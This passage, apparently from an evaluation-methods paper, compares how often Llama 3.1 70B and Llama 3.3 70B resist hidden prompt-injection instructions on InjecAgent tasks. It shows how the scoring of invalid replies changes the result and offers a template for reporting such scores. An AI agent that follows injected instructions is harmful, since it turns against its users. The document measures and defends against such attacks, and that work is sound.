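Wang and colleagues' results include a real version comparison whose direction depends on the scoring rule. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, the same 300 InjecAgent tasks. Many of the replies were invalid, meaning that the scorer could not interpret them: 92 from the older version and 47 from the newer one. These are the shares of attacks each version resisted:

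| Invalid replies count as | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.3 | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 35.1% | 31.2% | −3.9 points | −13 to +5 |
| Successful attacks | 24.3% | 26.3% | +2.0 points | −5 to +9 |
| Resisted attacks | 55.0% | 42.0% | −13.0 points | −21 to −5 |

The intervals treat the two sets of replies as independent samples. If the same share *s* of each version's invalid replies would have been harmless in use, the older version resisted 73 + 92*s* attacks and the newer one resisted 79 + 47*s*. They tie when *s* is 6/45, or about 13%, and the newer version is worse above that share.

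The template below follows Wang and colleagues' advice to state the decision a score is meant to inform, how the scorer works, and what kinds of errors it makes. The entries are for a company that already runs Llama 3.1 in a similar agent and is considering the newer version.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to replace Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B |
| Causal question | The total effect of the swap on how often the agent resists hidden instructions |
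| Test setup | The same 300 tasks, a rule-based scorer and one run per version; the providers may since have changed the models they serve |
| Main result | −13.0 points (−21 to −5), counting invalid replies as resisted because the agent's software would not act on them |
| Other scoring rules | −3.9 points if invalid replies are missing, +2.0 if they are successful attacks |
| Break-even point | The newer version is worse if more than 13% of invalid replies are harmless |
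| Capability | GPQA accuracy rose from 46.7% to 50.0%; no adjustment, because the question is about the total effect |
| Other safety scores | AgentHarm safety fell from 0.78 to 0.39; average accuracy on R-Judge rose from 0.55 to 0.62 |
| Untested assumptions | The company's software ignores invalid replies, and real attacks resemble those in the test |
| Supported claim | In this setup, the swap would probably let more attacks through |
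| Unsupported claim | Meta's newer training made the model more willing to follow hidden instructions |
| Next check | Read the 139 invalid replies, then rerun both versions with software that asks again after an invalid reply |

A researcher asking whether the model itself had become easier to manipulate could use the same template with −3.9 points as the main result. She would have to add the assumption that each version's valid replies are representative of how it would have handled the other tasks. This assumption is uncertain because, across the panel, the more capable models gave more valid replies.
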